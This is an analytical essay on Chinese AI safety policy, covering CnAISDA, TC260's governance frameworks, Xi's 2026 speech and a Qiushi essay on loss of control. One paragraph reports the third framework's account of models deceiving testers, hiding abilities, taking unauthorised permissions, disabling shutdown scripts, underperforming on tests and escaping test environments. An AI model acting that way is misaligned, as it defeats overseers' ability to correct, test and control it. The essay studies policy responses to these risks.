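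In August 2024, Sheehan suggested watching for whether China created institutions for frontier AI safety or gave more power to existing ones. A body like the British and American AI safety institutes would be a particularly strong signal. Another sign would be regulators requiring developers to carry out the evaluations that Chinese laboratories were already running. Judging the safety clause by these signs assumes that it is at least partly about frontier AI risks. If the drafters mainly had everyday harms in mind, the rules on labelling and AI companions also count as oversight, and China's record looks better.

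### A safety institute that doesn't test models

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

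CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. The British and American institutes test models themselves, for example to see whether they can help with biological or cyber attacks. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would do this, and it places no requirements on Chinese developers. Three of its members run their own evaluations. Some of these tests check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, and others check for output that the government thinks harms the national image. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

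The association's leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. They suspect that the government mainly wanted a seat in global discussions, although they think the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts "development" first.

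China therefore only partly meets Sheehan's first test. CnAISDA is a counterpart to the foreign institutes, and it has given more standing to people who worry about frontier AI risks. But the core mission of the institutes Sheehan had in mind was testing advanced models, which CnAISDA was not set up to do. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so CnAISDA's coalition structure is not the problem.

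### Laws passed and promised

China's legislature has added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the clause as mainly a policy signal that restates China's commitment to both development and safety. It gives developers no new binding duties and does not directly address specific risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Concordia AI sees the revision as typical of China's strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

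That strategy may be changing. At the legislature's annual session in 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research into AI legislation. By the end of July, the state planning agency was promising to speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail on 3 November. He promised faster work on a "foundational and comprehensive" law, further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. The article adds that China still had no unified national AI law.

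Rules covering the "whole life cycle" could reach models that laboratories use only internally, which the Interim Measures exempt. But Wang promised standards and ethical norms for this purpose, and many Chinese standards are only recommendations. In Caixin's account, he also gave no date for the law.

Sheehan's second test was whether evaluations would become part of regulation. China already required evaluations for chatbots, but these mostly cover content. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that regulators have since used these tools for other purposes, including "emerging safeguards" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. China therefore has a way to require testing, but it has yet to show that it will use it for risks involving loss of control or weapons.

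### Three frameworks from TC260

The most detailed official writing on AI's dangers comes from TC260, which works under the CAC. It has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition, available in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), divides responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users. Colville played down this edition's closing warning about human control.

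*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found the second edition more detailed on catastrophic risks than the first. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, it also said that AI might become self-aware and seek to break free of human control.

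The second edition was weaker on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 recognised that criminals could use them to train malicious models. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer called unsatisfying. This is a large problem for China because its companies release so many of their models as open source.

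TC260 released the third edition of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to 钛媒体's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five governing principles. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to foresee and control it.

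The edition also describes how a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to launch a cyberattack. These risks are different from the forbidden content that the chatbot rules mainly address, and they go well beyond the concerns about jobs and privacy in question 97.

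*Anquan* remains a broad word in the same document, however, even though this edition is the closest to Western discussions of AI safety. Its list of safety risks in the AI supply chain includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software, a reference to American policy.

None of the three editions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the second to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster. They note that within four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a list of standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those, on labelling, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 began recruiting organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

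China has moved more slowly on catastrophic risks. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), TC260 had already called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, and in 2026 it was still calling for research into them. In September 2025 it issued emergency response guidelines that include a scheme for classifying and grading AI incidents, but Concordia AI notes that these do not explicitly address frontier AI risks.

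It is also unclear how far the frameworks are a response to the safety clause. TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and the preface to the third does not mention the Third Plenum. The first came out less than two months after the plenum, so a connection is plausible, but a committee would probably have needed longer than that to write it from scratch.

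Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second edition was mainly for Chinese readers, although all three editions came out with English translations, which could suggest a diplomatic purpose. TC260 released the second edition during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and the first edition had already led to domestic standards. The third edition also came out during the annual cybersecurity week.

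### From the Politburo to *Qiushi*

China's leaders have become more explicit about AI risks since the decision. The published summary of the April 2025 Politburo study session mentioned risks only in general terms. On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before, and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also repeated his 2025 call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time with the stated aim of always keeping AI under human control. TC260 included almost the same list in its third framework two months later, which suggests that officials treated the speech as an instruction.

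The speech was to an international audience about global governance, though, and Xi gave no timetable for domestic rules. The first of his four proposals was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk and control.

The starkest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November.

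*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Most of the essay covers other topics, including deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons, poor countries' lack of computing power and American export controls. Its author uses the danger to argue for more international cooperation, and says in the passage on human survival that no country can handle such risks alone.

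People who argue that China would cooperate on AI safety now have better evidence than the safety clause, and some no longer rely on the clause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, keeps a memo of encouraging Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Neither the July 2026 version nor the October update mentions the Third Plenum. The memo opens with Xi's Shanghai speech, and the update added a passage from TC260's third framework. These sources mention control directly, while in the plenum's clause it has to be inferred from the clause's position or the meaning of *anquan*.

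The memo is less useful for understanding what China does at home. It cites international declarations and statements by officials and scientists to show a willingness to coordinate, but it cites no Chinese rule that requires anything of developers. It also calls CnAISDA "China's own AI safety institute" without mentioning that CnAISDA does not test models.

### Reasons for doubt

Analysts who take Chinese concern about AI safety seriously also provide some of the best evidence against a strong reading of the clause. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about safety. He quoted a Party saying popular with policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A year later, Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and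 practice", and that its evaluations for frontier AI risks lagged behind America's. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 gave leaders new confidence, and they encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster.

TC260's third framework has the same priorities. It says development and safety deserve equal weight, but then calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also wants regulators to tolerate mistakes in new products by trying them out in controlled "sandboxes". The framework does address loss of control, but its emphasis on innovation suggests that innovation would take precedence if a safety rule threatened to slow Chinese companies down.

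Chinese specialists also disagree about how urgent the danger is. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a long report that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The incidents that TC260 described in September 2026 may have changed some minds about the timing, but the ranking is still a reason not to treat the alarm in *Qiushi* as the settled view of the Chinese state.

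In May 2026 Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform for frontier AI risks, reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings show that developers have made little progress on loss of control, the risk for which China has the fewest rules. They can't show whether Chinese oversight failed, because they measure models and not regulation.

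Chinese companies' plans add to the concern. In 2024, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge. It now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea", though TC260 had warned readers to be vigilant about it. However, Concordia AI's autumn briefs report a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in the Kimi models.

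A broader objection is that Party documents are easy to issue and only actions count. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, after its generative AI rules, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. According to the newsletter, China's lively academic debate has also had little effect on policy. If so, the quotations from worried professors that fill much of MIRI's memo are weak evidence of what regulators will do. The companion rules of April 2026 bind companies, but they hardly weaken the argument for frontier AI risks.

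The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks on AI that China and the United States agreed to hold in 2026 need more than support from the top. Unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through on decisions, that support produces "a channel rather than a process". In China, CnAISDA is not such an agency. The CAC comes closer, but so far only for what chatbots tell the public.

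Sheehan accepts much of this. He writes that Americans can't simply take Chinese officials' word for it when they say they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it. But he argues that what officials say is still informative when someone can question them, because a long technical discussion tends to reveal whether they have thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. China also has a record of turning guidance into rules, as it did with labelling. That record gives the frameworks more weight than ordinary declarations, though it comes from content regulation, where the Party's own interests were plain from the start.
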